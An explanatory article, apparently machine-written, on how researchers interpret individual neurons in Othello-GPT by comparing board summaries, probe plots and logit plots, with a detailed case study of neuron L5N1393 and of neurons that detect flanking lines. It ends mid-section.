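# Identifying Othello-GPT neurons: what a logit plot adds to the boards that activate them

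## Othello-GPT, its neurons and the two plots

Othello-GPT is a small transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello. In *Emergent world representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained it only on lists of moves. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to work out how a trained network produces its outputs, have studied it since. The game has exact rules, so anyone can check a guess about the model's inner parts against them.

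A neuron in Othello-GPT computes one number, its activation, from the model's internal state, and then changes that state in proportion to the number. There are two quick ways to find out what a neuron is for. One is to average the boards on which its activation is highest, which gives a board summary. The other is to work out from the neuron's output weights which moves it makes more or less likely and draw the result on the board, which gives a logit plot. For neurons in the later layers, the logit plot often singles out one move and shows whether the neuron makes it more or less likely, which no collection of boards can show. But the logit plot covers only the neuron's direct effect on the output, and leaves out any effect it has through later layers.

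### The flanking rule

Black and White take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. A move is legal only if the empty square has at least one flanking line, which runs in one of the eight directions through one or more of the opponent's discs, without a gap, to a disc of the player's own. The move captures the opponent's discs on every flanking line, and they flip to the player's colour. A player with no flanking line anywhere misses the turn, and the game ends when neither side can move.

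Letters here name the rows from the top and digits the columns from the left, starting at 0. The middle of the board at the start of a game, with Black to move, looks like this:

```
      2   3   4   5
C     .   .   x   .
D     .   M   T   x
E     x   T   M   .
F     .   x   .   .
```

M marks a disc belonging to the player about to move ("mine"), T marks one of the opponent's ("theirs"), and x marks a legal move. C4 is legal because the square below it, D4, is theirs and the one below that, E4, is mine. C3 also touches the disc at D4, diagonally, but it is not legal because the next square on that diagonal is empty rather than mine.

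Suppose Black plays C4. The disc on D4 turns black, leaving White with one disc, on E3. White can now legally play C3, C5 or E5. The disc on D3 is still black, but it has gone from "mine" to "theirs" because it is now White's turn.

### The model and its training

Othello-GPT's input is the list of moves so far, one token per move, with no picture of the board. Its output is a score for each possible next move. Discs cover the four centre squares from the start, so there are 60 squares to play on. Nanda (2023), in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, counts one more token in the released model, for a pass.

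Othello-GPT has eight layers, numbered 0 to 7, and a vector of 512 numbers, the residual stream, runs through all of them. In each layer, eight attention heads first bring in information from earlier moves, and then a multilayer perceptron (MLP) of 2,048 neurons processes the result. Both heads and neurons read from the residual stream and add their output to it. The final vector is therefore the sum of the starting vector, the outputs of all the heads and all 16,384 neurons, and some constants. The logit plot depends on this. LayerNorm then rescales the final vector, and a matrix called the unembedding turns it into one score per move, the logit. Softmax converts the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) puts the size of the whole model at 25.3 million parameters, which is tiny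 by the standards of language models.

Li and colleagues trained Othello-GPT on 20 million synthetic games in which both sides chose legal moves at random. If K moves are legal, each is equally likely to come next, so the best possible prediction gives each legal move a probability of 1/K and every illegal move zero. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes the model's task in the same way. After Black's C4 in the example, the ideal output is one third each for C3, C5 and E5.

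The trained model comes close to this ideal. In the games that Nanda inspected, legal moves had nearly identical log probabilities of around −2 (about 13% each), while illegal moves had log probabilities of around −11, or less than one in 50,000. This near-equality fits Nanda's simple account of the training data, in which each move is chosen uniformly from the legal moves. Li and colleagues instead describe their sampling as uniform over the leaves of the game tree, which taken literally would favour moves with more continuations.

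Li and colleagues found that Othello-GPT's top choice was illegal 0.01% of the time, against 93.29% for an untrained copy. Memorization does not explain this result, because when they trained another copy without any of the games that begin with one particular first move, a quarter of the game tree, its error rate was still only 0.02%. In November 2026, Cao and colleagues applied a stricter measure, the total probability that the model puts on illegal moves. This total stays low but grows during the game, reaching 7.1% at move 58.

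### Mine, theirs and the probe

A description of the boards that activate a neuron has to use categories that match what the model computes. Black, white and empty turned out to be a poor match, though they are the obvious categories.

The evidence came from linear probes, which are learned directions in the residual stream. The dot product of the stream with a probe's direction indicates whether, say, square D1 is empty. Researchers run the model on many games and fit the probe to the known boards, keeping the model fixed. Li and colleagues fitted probes for black, white and empty at every layer, and the error rate never fell below 20%. A more powerful, non-linear probe reduced it to 1.7%. They concluded that if the model represented the board, it did not do so in a simple linear form.

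Nanda found the linear form a few months later, prompted by neuron 1393 in layer 5 (L5N1393). It fired on a certain colour pattern on some moves and on the same pattern with the colours swapped on others. The model plays both sides, so the next move depends on whether each disc belongs to the player about to move, which colour indicates only indirectly.

A linear probe cannot recover colour from this representation. Suppose a direction in the residual stream has a positive value when D3 is mine and a negative value when it is theirs. A positive value then means black when Black is to move, but white one move later, so averaged over a game the direction carries no information about colour. Adding a second direction for whose turn it is does not help, because black corresponds to "mine and Black to move" or "theirs and White to move", and no weighted sum of the two facts separates those cases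 from the other two. A non-linear probe can combine the two facts, and Nanda suspected that the earlier non-linear probe had learned to do so.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* that linear probes for black, white and empty reached only about 75% accuracy, while linear probes for mine, theirs and empty reached 99% by layer 4 and 99.6% at their best. A probe that identified empty squares perfectly and guessed the colour of the rest at random would also score roughly 75%, since about half the squares are empty over an average game.

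High probe accuracy shows only that the information is present. To test whether the model uses it, Nanda and colleagues pushed the residual stream along a probe direction to turn one of the opponent's discs into one of the current player's, then compared the model's predicted moves with the legal moves on the edited board. The model averaged 0.10 errors per position with the edit and 2.72 without it. Later work has not overturned this result. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, again report 99% accuracy for linear probes, though they argue that the separate directions are projections of a more structured code that binds squares to owners. Singh and colleagues got 99.4% after layer 5. When they removed the probe's directions from the residual stream and trained a new probe on what was left, accuracy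 fell to 33%, no better than chance, so there seems to be no second copy of the board at that point in the model.

A probe has three directions per square, but two are enough, because adding the same amount to all three scores doesn't change the softmax output. Nanda uses "mine minus theirs" and "empty minus the average of mine and theirs". A probe plot compares a neuron's weights with these two directions for each square. For input weights, the plot indicates which discs the neuron responds to. For output weights, it indicates which squares' recorded state the neuron changes.

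### From activations to a board summary

Unlike the probe plot, which is computed from weights, the board summary is computed from games. Nanda ran the model on 50 games, about 3,000 positions, and recorded the neuron's activation at each position. He then took the 30 positions with the highest activation, the top 1%, and averaged the board over them, one square at a time. He had considered running tens of thousands of games, but the small sample was enough to make patterns visible.

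If mine counts as 1, theirs as −1 and empty as 0, an average of 0 for a square can mean that it was always empty, or that it was mine half the time and theirs the other half. Keeping two averages distinguishes these cases, one for how often the square is empty and one for how often its disc, when it has one, is mine. Game records store discs as black and white, and reversing the sign of the whole board on every second move converts them to mine and theirs. *othello gpt 0* (2025), a blog post that replicates much of this work on a 6 × 6 board, does this in one line of code.

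The averages should be compared with each square's base rate, since corners stay empty for most of a game and the four centre squares are never empty. If a corner is empty in 28 of the 30 top positions, that is little evidence of a preference when the corner is empty in, say, 90% of all positions. Ideally, the base rate should come from positions at the same stage of the game, because a neuron that fires late will have full boards in its summary whatever else it responds to.

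Thirty positions is also a small sample. For a square that is mine half the time, chance moves the average by about nine percentage points in either direction, and by more if several of the positions come from the same game. With 64 squares and two averages for each, a few differences of twenty points will turn up by chance. Chance is a less likely explanation for a square that is theirs in all 30 positions.

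Even a clean summary shows only the properties that were averaged. Nanda suggests also averaging which square the last move filled and which discs it turned over, since a neuron that responds to those may show no clear pattern in a summary of mine, theirs and empty. And if a neuron fires for either of two patterns, the average is a mixture that may match neither. Singh and colleagues dealt with both problems by fitting a decision tree to each neuron, because a tree can represent alternative patterns and they included the last move and the overturned discs among its inputs. For 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5, trees only four questions deep explained more than 70% of the variation in activation. That is a good result for such small trees, but more than half the layer still lacks a short description of this type.

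### From output weights to a logit plot

Each neuron has two vectors of 512 numbers, its input weights w_in and its output weights w_out. If x is the residual stream as it reaches the MLP, the neuron's activation is

a(x) = GELU(w_in · x + b)

where b is a constant and GELU is a curve that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and squeezes negative ones towards zero. The neuron then adds a(x) times w_out to the residual stream. Its output always lies along the same line. Only the amount varies from board to board.

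The logit of square s is the dot product of the final residual stream with that square's column of the unembedding, u_s, after LayerNorm has divided the stream by a scale σ. Because the final stream is a sum, the logit is a sum too, and the neuron's own term in it is

direct effect on s = a(x) (w_out · u_s) / σ

LayerNorm also subtracts the vector's mean and multiplies each entry by a learned weight, but those operations are linear, so we can fold them into u_s beforehand. But the scale σ depends on the entire stream, including this neuron's contribution, so the formula is exact only if σ keeps the value it had in that run.

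At any one position, a(x) and σ are the same for all squares, so they determine how strong the pattern is and whether its sign flips, and the differences between squares come entirely from w_out · u_s. The logit plot shows these dot products. It depends only on the weights, so it is the same for every board. It doesn't show how often or how strongly the neuron fires, and a neuron with a striking plot may hardly ever be active.

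An invented example shows how to read a logit plot. Black has just played C4, and White can legally play C3 but not D5 or F3. In this example, the residual stream has two dimensions instead of 512, LayerNorm doesn't subtract the mean, and w_out is (2, 1). The neuron's activation is 1.5 and σ is 3, so a(x)/σ is 0.5.

| Square | u_s | w_out · u_s | Direct effect on the logit | Probability before | Probability after |
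|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C3 | (1, 1) | 3 | +1.5 | 33% | 67% |
| D5 | (1, −1) | 1 | +0.5 | 33% | 24% |
| F3 | (−1, 1) | −1 | −0.5 | 33% | 9% |

The last two columns assume that the rest of the model gives the three squares equal logits. D5's logit goes up, but its probability goes down because C3's logit goes up by more. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. A positive value in a logit plot therefore does not by itself mean that the neuron favours the move. Subtracting the plot's average across all moves corrects for this. Here the average is 1, and the corrected values are +2, 0 and −2, which give the same probabilities but no longer suggest that the neuron favours D5.

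In the games Nanda looked at, legal and illegal moves differed by about 9 in log probability, which is also the difference between their logits. The push of 1.5 in the example is a sixth of that, so for a neuron of this strength to make a move legal in the model's output, other neurons would also have to raise the move's logit.

If the activation is negative, every effect changes sign, and the neuron lowers the squares that the plot shows as raised. With GELU the reversal is always weak, since the curve never goes below about −0.17, as Maar (2025) notes in *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*. At an activation of −0.15, the neuron above would lower C3 from 33% to 30% and raise F3 to 37%. Reading the plot as the effect of a firing neuron is therefore usually safe in Othello-GPT. It is less safe in newer language models, whose neurons multiply two signals together. In *GLUScope*,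 Gerstner and Schütze (2026) distinguish four combinations of signs for such neurons and find that the combinations sometimes have quite different functions.

### Direct effects and the rest

The formula covers only a neuron's direct effect on the output, but a neuron can also affect the output through later layers. A neuron in layer 2 adds its vector to the residual stream, which the heads and neurons of five further layers take as input before the unembedding is applied. The neuron's main effect may be to change what those layers compute. A neuron in layer 7 has no later layers to act through, so its direct effect is its whole effect, apart from a slight influence on σ.

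To measure a neuron's total effect, a researcher has to run the model again with the neuron's activation changed. Ablation sets the activation to zero or to an average value, while patching replaces it with the activation from a different game. Singh and colleagues ablated the neurons that their trees had linked to one flanking line, and in one position the logit of the legal move D1 fell from 8.56 to 4.05. The illegal squares had logits of about 2.2, so D1 still ranked among the legal moves. A logit plot alone could not have produced these figures, which include both direct and indirect effects.

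Still, two of Nanda's findings suggest that the logit plot would be informative in this model. Nanda drew it for the neurons with the highest average activation in each layer. The boards were mostly blank, and many neurons seemed to connect to a single move. Nanda inspected the plots by eye and used a cut-off that Nanda calls arbitrary, so this does not establish how common such neurons are. Nanda also added up direct effects by layer in a few positions and found that the MLPs of layers 5 and 6 contributed a good deal to the logits.

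A neuron's board summary might show the line that makes C3 legal for White: C3 empty, D3 theirs, E3 mine. Quite possibly the neuron raises the logit for C3, but the summary is equally compatible with a neuron that lowers it, perhaps to offset others that have raised it too far, or with one that has no direct effect on any move and passes the pattern on to a later layer. The logit plot shows whether the neuron raises or lowers C3. It cannot confirm that the neuron passes the pattern on, since a neuron with no function would also have a nearly blank plot. Nor does a plot with a single bright square at C3 show which of the several lines through C3 the neuron responds to, or whether it responds to a line at all.

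Sometimes a neuron's input and output weights correspond to the same move. One layer-5 neuron in the 6 × 6 model of *othello gpt 0* has input weights that match an empty square, an opponent's disc and a disc of the player to move, in that order along the edge of the board. Its output weights raise the logit of that empty square.

Apart Research's *OthelloScope*, an early tool that began as a hackathon entry, showed both kinds of view side by side for Othello-GPT's MLP neurons. According to *Understand the interpretation of Othello*, a blog post that walks through the tool, users could look up how a neuron affects the logits of the 60 squares, which positions activate it, and how well it separates the current player's discs from the opponent's. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the internals of language models, still uses this pairing in an automated method that labels model components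 from the text around their strongest activation and their top ten logits.

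## Neuron L5N1393: agreement on one square, conflict on another

*Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* examines L5N1393 with more methods than any other neuron. This neuron also led Nanda to think in terms of "mine" and "theirs". The input-side views and the logit plot both link it to a move to C0, but they conflict on D1, the next square on the diagonal. D1 holds an opponent's disc whenever the neuron fires most strongly, so nobody can play there, yet the neuron slightly raises D1's logit. Nanda noticed the conflict in 2023 and left it unresolved.

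### How one changed move led to the neuron

Nanda came across L5N1393 while comparing the model's runs on two inputs. The first was the opening 30 moves of an arbitrary game, and the second was the same except that he replaced the last move, H0, with G0. The next player can legally play C0 after H0 but not after G0. Because the inputs share their first 29 moves, the model computes much the same things for both, and a large difference between the runs is probably related to the changed move.

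The geometry suggests what the change does. G0, F1, E2 and D3 lie on one diagonal, so a disc played on G0 can capture discs on F1 and E2. A disc played on H0 cannot turn over E2, and neither move can turn over D1. Here is one arrangement that would fit, showing only the squares that matter:

```
      After H0                  After G0
      0   1   2   3             0   1   2   3
C     x                   C     .
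D         T       T       D         T       T
E             M           E             T
F         M       .       F         T       .
G     .                   G     T
H     T                   H     .
```

On the left, C0, D1 and E2 form a flanking line for the player about to move. On the right, E2 holds an opponent's disc instead, and the player has no disc closing the line. This is a reconstruction based on the rules and the neuron's observed responses, not the board from Nanda's game.

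Nanda then patched activations from the H0 run into the G0 run, one component at a time, and measured how much of C0's logit came back:

recovery = (patched logit − G0 logit) / (H0 logit − G0 logit)

A value of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and 1 means it fully restored C0's logit. Among whole layers, the MLPs of layers 0, 5 and 6 mattered a lot, the MLP of layer 4 and the attention heads of layer 7 mattered a little, and the rest hardly mattered. Patching each of the about 16,000 neurons would have taken too long, so Nanda tried only those whose activations differed most between the two runs. Several had a sizeable effect, and patching L5N1393 alone recovered about 75% of the logit.

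A 75% recovery is striking for one neuron, but it is 75% of a difference in logits, not probabilities. If C0's log probability fell from −2, the usual value for a legal move, to −11, the usual value for an illegal one, recovering 75% of the drop would bring it back to about −4.25. That is a probability of 1.4%, compared with 13% for an ordinary legal move.

The result also depends on the direction of the patch. When Nanda copied single activations the other way, from the G0 run into the H0 run, no single neuron was necessary, because C0 kept most of its logit whichever one he replaced. He attributes this partly to dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network at each step so that it cannot rely on any one of them. Li and colleagues trained Othello-GPT with dropout, which encourages a network to compute the same thing in several places. L5N1393 can therefore supply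 most of C0's logit when the other neurons have the values that go with an illegal C0, but this does not show that it normally supplies three quarters of the logit, and all of the evidence comes from one pair of games.

The 75% was also well above the neuron's direct effect on C0. Apart from small changes in the LayerNorm scale, the rest must have come through layers 6 and 7. The patch noticeably changed some layer-6 neurons, and it weakened a layer-7 neuron that strongly lowers C0's logit. The logit plot for L5N1393 therefore leaves out a substantial part of the neuron's effect in this experiment.

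### The diagonal on the input side

The board summary for L5N1393 is unusually consistent. In the 30 positions with the highest activation, out of about 3,000, D1 was always theirs and E2 was always mine.

C0, the square that the patching experiment was about, does not stand out in this summary. Nanda's published picture for this neuron shows only mine against theirs, so if C0 is empty in all 30 positions, it appears white, just like an unrelated square that is mine as often as theirs. Nanda also tried averaging how often each square is empty, but even if C0 were always empty, that would be weaker evidence for C0 than the records for D1 and E2 are for those squares, because squares at the edge of the board are often empty anyway.

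Nanda warns that such summaries can produce "interpretability illusions". The top 1% of positions may share a pattern that does not describe what the neuron does in the other 99%.

The probe plot uses no games, so it avoids this problem. The neuron's input weights mostly matched C0 empty, D1 theirs and E2 mine, which is a complete flanking line where playing C0 captures the disc on D1. This confirms the two squares from the board summary and adds the third, which the summary lacked.

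According to Nanda, the probe's directions together account for 64% of L5N1393's input weights. The probe has 124 useful directions in a space of 512 dimensions (two per square, less the "empty" direction for the four centre squares), so a random vector would have about 24% of its squared length in the space they span. If Nanda's figure is also a share of squared length, the neuron responds to the board far more than chance would explain, but over a third of its input weights lie outside the probe's directions. The 64% covers every square on the board, so the three squares of the diagonal account for less.

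Nanda gave the figure as a safeguard, because a probe plot can look meaningful even for a neuron that mostly responds to something other than the board. He calls the analysis deliberately rough. The probe's directions are not perpendicular, so the plot may count some of the same weight twice. He also trained the probe on the residual stream after layer 6, whereas L5N1393 takes its input in layer 5. The probe still worked well on the stream after layer 4, so the mismatch is probably not serious, but part of the missing 36% may come from the probe rather than the neuron.

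A single neuron can check three squares at once because its constant b sets a threshold. In an invented example, each condition that holds adds 1 to w_in · x, each condition that fails subtracts 1, and b is −2:

| Board | C0 | D1 | E2 | w_in · x + b | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flanking line present | empty (+1) | theirs (+1) | mine (+1) | 1 | 0.84 |
| E2 captured | empty (+1) | theirs (+1) | theirs (−1) | −1 | −0.16 |
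| C0 filled and E2 captured | mine (−1) | theirs (+1) | theirs (−1) | −3 | −0.004 |

The neuron's activation is positive only when the line is complete, so one wrong square switches it off. If the reconstruction above is right, playing G0 instead of H0 switched it off in this way.

### The logit plot

The output weights of L5N1393 raise the logit of C0 strongly and the logit of D1 slightly.

With D1 theirs and E2 mine, the player about to move can capture D1 by playing C0, if C0 is empty. But if F3 is empty, the same two discs also let the opponent capture E2 by playing F3 on the following turn. A neuron that tracked the opponent's possible replies could have the same averages for D1 and E2, so the board summary can't distinguish it from one that tracks the current player's move. The value at C0 in the logit plot can, because it shows that the neuron makes C0, the move available now, more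 likely.

This agreement is a little less impressive than it looks, because Nanda picked L5N1393 for its effect on C0. That made a high value at C0 likely but not certain, since the whole effect could have gone through later layers.

The increase at D1 is harder to explain. No player can place a disc on an occupied square, and D1 held an opponent's disc in all 30 top positions. The input weights also favour a disc there. Nanda calls the increase "wildly inconsistent" with the rest of the evidence.

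Nanda describes the two effects only as "a lot" and "a bit", without numbers. The increase at D1 probably does little harm to the model's predictions, since a small increase from one neuron will not close the usual gap between illegal and legal moves. It also doesn't look like a uniform shift across all moves, which would cancel in the softmax, because Nanda singles out D1 alongside C0. But it is a problem for the interpretation, because if L5N1393 only promoted C0 when the diagonal was present, and the logit plot showed exactly that, D1 should be blank or negative.

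### Activations with and without the diagonal

To test whether the diagonal describes the neuron, Nanda looked at the full range of its activations, not just the top 1%. He ran the model on many games and sorted the positions by whether they had C0 empty, D1 theirs and E2 mine. He then made a spectrum plot, which is a histogram of the activations in each group. If the neuron responds only to the diagonal, its activations should be high in positions with the diagonal and low in the others.

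Nanda describes the diagonal as necessary but not sufficient for a high activation. As expected, nearly all the high activations occurred in positions with the diagonal. But many positions with the diagonal had negative activations, which for GELU means that the neuron was practically off.

The first of these results is stronger than it may look in the plot. Nanda scaled each histogram to add up to 100%, so the heights of the bars do not show how many positions are in each group. Suppose that one position in twenty has the diagonal. A bar in the group without the diagonal then represents nineteen times as many positions as a bar of the same height in the group with it. For almost all the high activations to come from the smaller group, the neuron must very rarely fire strongly without the diagonal.

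The negative activations show that something else can keep the neuron off even when all three squares are right. In the invented example above, the complete line brings the input to 1. If other parts of the input subtract 1.5, the total is −0.5 and the activation is about −0.15. The extra condition might involve other squares, the most recent move or the stage of the game. The 36% of the input weights outside the probe's directions could respond to conditions unrelated to the current board.

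Nanda concluded that L5N1393 is plausibly "monosemantic-ish", meaning it has roughly one purpose, but a narrower one than the three squares suggest. He proposed looking at the positions with the diagonal where the neuron activates most and least, and refining the description until the two histograms separated. The next step would be to replace the activation with its average and check that the logits change as the description predicts. He left this work to others. The decision trees that Singh and colleagues fitted in 2025 automate the search for extra conditions to add to the description.

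Even a clean spectrum plot would not prove that a neuron has a single purpose, because a very rare second pattern might look like noise or never appear in the games a researcher has run. It is also unclear how much overlap to allow between activations with the pattern and activations without it. Nanda points out that it would be unreasonable to require the weakest activation with the pattern to exceed the strongest one without it. He suggests asking instead whether the activations outside the pattern improve the model's predictions or contribute nothing on average.

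### Possible explanations of the D1 increase

Nanda does not explain the value at D1, but he says that neurons in general may have a weaker second use, and that directions in the residual stream may overlap, either because the model benefits from the overlap or because it has too many things to represent. He also warns that a logit plot can fail for a neuron that mostly works through later layers. Applying these ideas to D1 is conjecture, but someone could check all the resulting predictions on the published model.

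L5N1393 may also help a little to predict moves to D1, but the other evidence does not favour this explanation. If it does help, there should be positions where D1 is empty and legal and the neuron has a small positive activation, and removing the neuron there should make D1 less likely. The board summary could easily miss these positions because it covers only the top 1%. The obvious second pattern would be the same diagonal moved along by one square, with D1 empty, E2 theirs and F3 mine, but the neuron's input weights favour the opposite state on both D1 and E2, so that pattern would tend to switch it off. Another line through D1 could still activate the neuron, but Nanda describes no such line in the probe plot. Nearly all the high activations go with the C0 diagonal, so a second use would have to rely on weak ones.

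The increase might instead come from the unembedding. Suppose that the neuron's output weights point exactly along C0's column of the unembedding, so that w_out = k · u_C0 for some positive number k. The logit plot then shows

value at C0 = k (u_C0 · u_C0)
value at D1 = k (u_C0 · u_D1)

If the columns for C0 and D1 are not perpendicular, the plot will show a nonzero value for D1 even if the neuron's only function is to promote C0. A small positive overlap would produce the plot Nanda describes. If this explanation is right, other neurons that promote C0 should also tend to raise D1, in about the same proportion, whichever flanking line they respond to. This is easy to test, because the overlap can be computed with one dot product, without running any games.

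Such an overlap would not necessarily cause errors, because other neurons could lower D1's logit whenever that square is occupied. Overlap is a common complication in this model. Baldwin (2024) introduced an artificial feature into the games, a directional bias in how a player moves. The probes were highly accurate, but the model's representation of the feature was hard to edit because it was entangled with others.

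Later layers may also offset the neuron's direct effect on D1. By layer 5 the model has largely worked out the board, so the neurons in layers 6 and 7 have the information they need to lower the logit of an occupied square. If they respond to L5N1393, its total effect on D1 could be zero or negative even though its direct effect is positive. Patching could show this by restoring L5N1393 in the G0 run, as Nanda did, but recording the logit of D1 as well as that of C0. The existing patching results make this explanation credible because they show that later layers respond to this neuron. It would explain why the increase at D1 does no harm, but not why the output weights have a D1 component. Explaining that component requires one of the other explanations or a further assumption, such as that it is part of a signal to later layers and overlaps with D1's column by accident.

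The evidence so far is stronger against a second use than against overlap, but no published measurement decides between them. Nanda generally combined several rough methods and trusted a description when they agreed. By that standard, the diagonal's role in promoting C0 is well supported, because games, input weights, output weights and patching all point to it, while only the logit plot supports the D1 value.

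### A neuron in a smaller model where the two sides agree

Alfred Wong found no such conflict in the 6 × 6 model of *othello gpt 0*. Wong trained this 6-million-parameter model on 2 million random games. It has eight layers, like the original, but its residual stream has 256 dimensions instead of 512. Its top choice is illegal 0.03% of the time.

L5N415 is the neuron in this model whose input and output weights correspond to the same move. Its flanking line is F1 empty, F2 theirs and F3 mine, and it promotes F1. (Wong counts columns from 1 and so calls these squares F2, F3 and F4.) Wong reports no increase for either occupied square.

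L5N415 has been tested less than L5N1393. Wong compared only its weights, and lists activation patching and spectrum plots among the experiments still to replicate. The D1 problem in L5N1393 also appeared in a comparison of weights, so the agreement in L5N415 is a real difference between the two neurons. But without a spectrum plot, it is unclear whether L5N415 fires whenever its line is present or, like L5N1393, only in some of those positions. For the remaining experiments, the post refers readers to an OthelloGPT tutorial by Nanda and Callum McDougall in the ARENA course.

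Wong compared the output weights with the probe's directions as well as with the unembedding, and unexpectedly found that the weights also matched E2 theirs and D3 mine. These two squares lie on a diagonal through F1 that the neuron's input pattern does not include. Taken at face value, these matches mean that the neuron detects discs along the edge and then adds information about discs on the diagonal.

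Wong's explanation is that the unembedding column for F1 overlaps with the probe's directions for E2 and D3. F1 is often legal when the discs on those squares are in those states, which is why the directions overlap. A neuron that promotes F1 therefore also changes what a probe finds at E2 and D3. In a follow-up post, Wong gives another example, the corner A0, whose column overlaps with the directions for A0 empty, B1 theirs and C2 mine. In the first post, Wong also says this overlap causes the board probes to become less accurate after the middle of layer 5, when neurons start to promote legal moves. The follow-up adds another possibility, that by then the model has worked out which moves are legal and no longer needs an accurate board.

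In L5N415, a square shows up on the output side only because two directions overlap. This makes overlap a more believable explanation for D1, but the kind of overlap Wong found would not by itself produce the increase. If the columns in the 8 × 8 model follow the same pattern, the column for C0 leans towards E2 mine, because the player's own disc on E2 closes the line from C0 through D1. The column for D1 leans towards E2 theirs, because a player moving to D1 needs an opponent's disc there to capture. On E2, at least, the two columns point in opposite directions, which would make their dot product smaller. A positive overlap between C0 and D1 would need another source, such as a tendency for the two moves to be legal at similar stages of the game, or a chance alignment left over from training.

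## Neurons that fire for several lines but promote one move

L5N1393 and L5N415 each seem to respond to a single flanking line. Many other neurons in the later layers respond to several lines that make the same move legal. A board summary of such a neuron averages over boards with different lines, which weakens the pattern. The logit plot can still have one bright square. But more careful descriptions of the boards usually also identify the move, and then the logit plot mainly adds whether the neuron raises or lowers that move's logit.

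### Counting the lines and the neurons that detect them

A move to the corner A0 can be legal in 18 ways. The flanking line can run along the row, down the column or along the diagonal, and in each direction it can include one to six of the opponent's discs before it reaches one of the player's own. Squares further in have more directions but less room in each. In their 2024 study of Othello-GPT, which Singh and colleagues later extended, Lin and colleagues put the number at 15 to 18 lines per square and 1,036 in total.

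The total of 1,036 appears to include lines that can't occur in a game. A square-by-square count gives 960 lines for the 60 squares where a player can move. The remaining 76 match the four centre squares, which would have 19 lines each, but discs cover those squares from the start.

Lin and colleagues treated each neuron as a yes-or-no detector that is "on" when its activation exceeds a threshold. Using 60,000 boards, they checked how closely the boards where a neuron was on matched the boards with at least one line from a given set. Their measure was the F1 score, which combines two fractions:

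precision = boards with a line where the neuron is on / all boards where the neuron is on

recall = boards with a line where the neuron is on / all boards with a line

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose 3,000 of the 60,000 boards have one of the neuron's lines, and the neuron is on for 2,970 of them and for 30 other boards. Precision, recall and F1 are then all 0.99. Accuracy would be a poor measure because a neuron that was never on would have 95% accuracy, but an F1 of 0.

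F1 was above 0.99 for 610 neurons, which is about ten per playable square but less than 4% of the neurons in the model. A neuron can score high on a whole set of lines while failing to detect one of them, because long lines are rare and missing one barely lowers the score. Lin and colleagues therefore looked for high recall on each line separately and high precision on the whole set.

The neurons in layers 4 to 6 that meet this standard cover 75.2% of all lines. When Lin and colleagues lowered the threshold to 0.9 and included neurons that serve more than one move, coverage rose to 90.6%, so together these neurons detect nearly everything that can make a move legal. If both figures are percentages of all 1,036 lines, the highest possible coverage is 92.7%, because the remaining lines cannot occur. The two results would then be about 81% and 98% of the lines that can occur.

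They also have a large direct effect on the move's logit. Lin and colleagues found that ablating them made the move less likely, except in the last layer. The move that a neuron's lines make legal should therefore stand out in its logit plot.

In selecting the 610 neurons, Lin and colleagues kept only those whose lines all lead to the same move. This filter excludes neurons that are active on every board, which would otherwise count as perfect detectors of all the lines at once. But it also means the study cannot show how common single-move neurons are compared with neurons that serve two or three moves. That each neuron's lines lead to one move is not a finding either, because the filter required it. The neurons' effect on that move's logit is better evidence, because the filter used only the boards on which they fire, not their output weights.

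### What averaging does to several lines

Take an invented neuron that fires for two lines to C0. One is the diagonal from L5N1393, with D1 theirs and E2 mine. The other runs along the row, with C1 theirs and C2 mine. Half of the neuron's top boards have the diagonal and the other half have the row. On the boards where a square isn't part of the line, it is mine as often as theirs. With mine as 1, theirs as −1 and empty as 0, the averages are:

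| Square | Boards with the diagonal | Boards with the row | All top boards |
|---|---|---|---|
| C0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D1 | −1 | 0 | −0.5 |
| E2 | +1 | 0 | +0.5 |
| C1 | 0 | −1 | −0.5 |
| C2 | 0 | +1 | +0.5 |

Every square in the two lines appears at half strength except C0, which they share and which is blank. If the neuron fired equally often for ten lines, a square in only one of them would average only +0.1 or −0.1. In a summary of 30 boards, chance alone moves an occupied square's average by about 0.18, so the lines would not stand out from the noise.

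A larger sample reduces the noise. With 2,000 boards, chance moves the average by only about 0.02, so a value of 0.1 would be detectable once the square's usual average is subtracted. But the averages still don't show which squares go together. They would look the same if the neuron fired for D1 theirs with C2 mine on half the boards and for C1 theirs with E2 mine on the other half, even though neither pair makes C0 legal.

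The logit plot depends only on the neuron's output weights. If those weights promote C0, the plot shows one bright square, however many lines activate the neuron.

The board summary may work better on real neurons than this example suggests. If a second line increases the activation further, the top boards will tend to have both lines at once, and the averages will be stronger. Lines in the same direction also share squares. Suppose a neuron responds equally often to the short diagonal (D1 theirs, E2 mine) and to the longer one (D1 and E2 theirs, F3 mine). D1 then stays at −1, E2 averages to 0 and F3 averages to +0.5. A reader might wonder about the gap at E2 but would easily notice D1.

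### Finding the move from the boards

C0 is blank in the table because every line to C0 requires it to be empty. A separate emptiness map would show C0 at 100%, regardless of the number of lines.

How clearly this identifies the move depends on the square's base rate. A value of 100% is strong evidence for a square near the centre but weak evidence for a corner or edge square, since players tend to fill those last.

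A map of legal moves works better. He, Ge and colleagues (2024) made such maps for a smaller Othello model in *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability*. For each component they studied, they took the 2,048 boards, out of 1.2 million, that activated it most and produced seven plots. One shows how often each square is a legal move. Others show the sum of mine, theirs and empty described above, where squares are empty, and which discs the last move flipped.

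In the last of these maps, C0 would be at 100% for the invented neuron, while a typical square is legal in roughly one position in eight. Even 30 boards would be enough to rule out chance. The board summary can identify the move about as clearly as the logit plot, but only if someone thinks of averaging legal moves, which the logit plot doesn't require. The map of legal moves would also look the same if the neuron lowered C0's logit instead of raising it.

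### Which lines one neuron can combine

A neuron fires when a weighted sum of the residual stream exceeds a threshold, which limits the sets of lines it can detect. Suppose each square contributes to the sum separately, by an amount that depends only on whether it is mine, theirs or empty.

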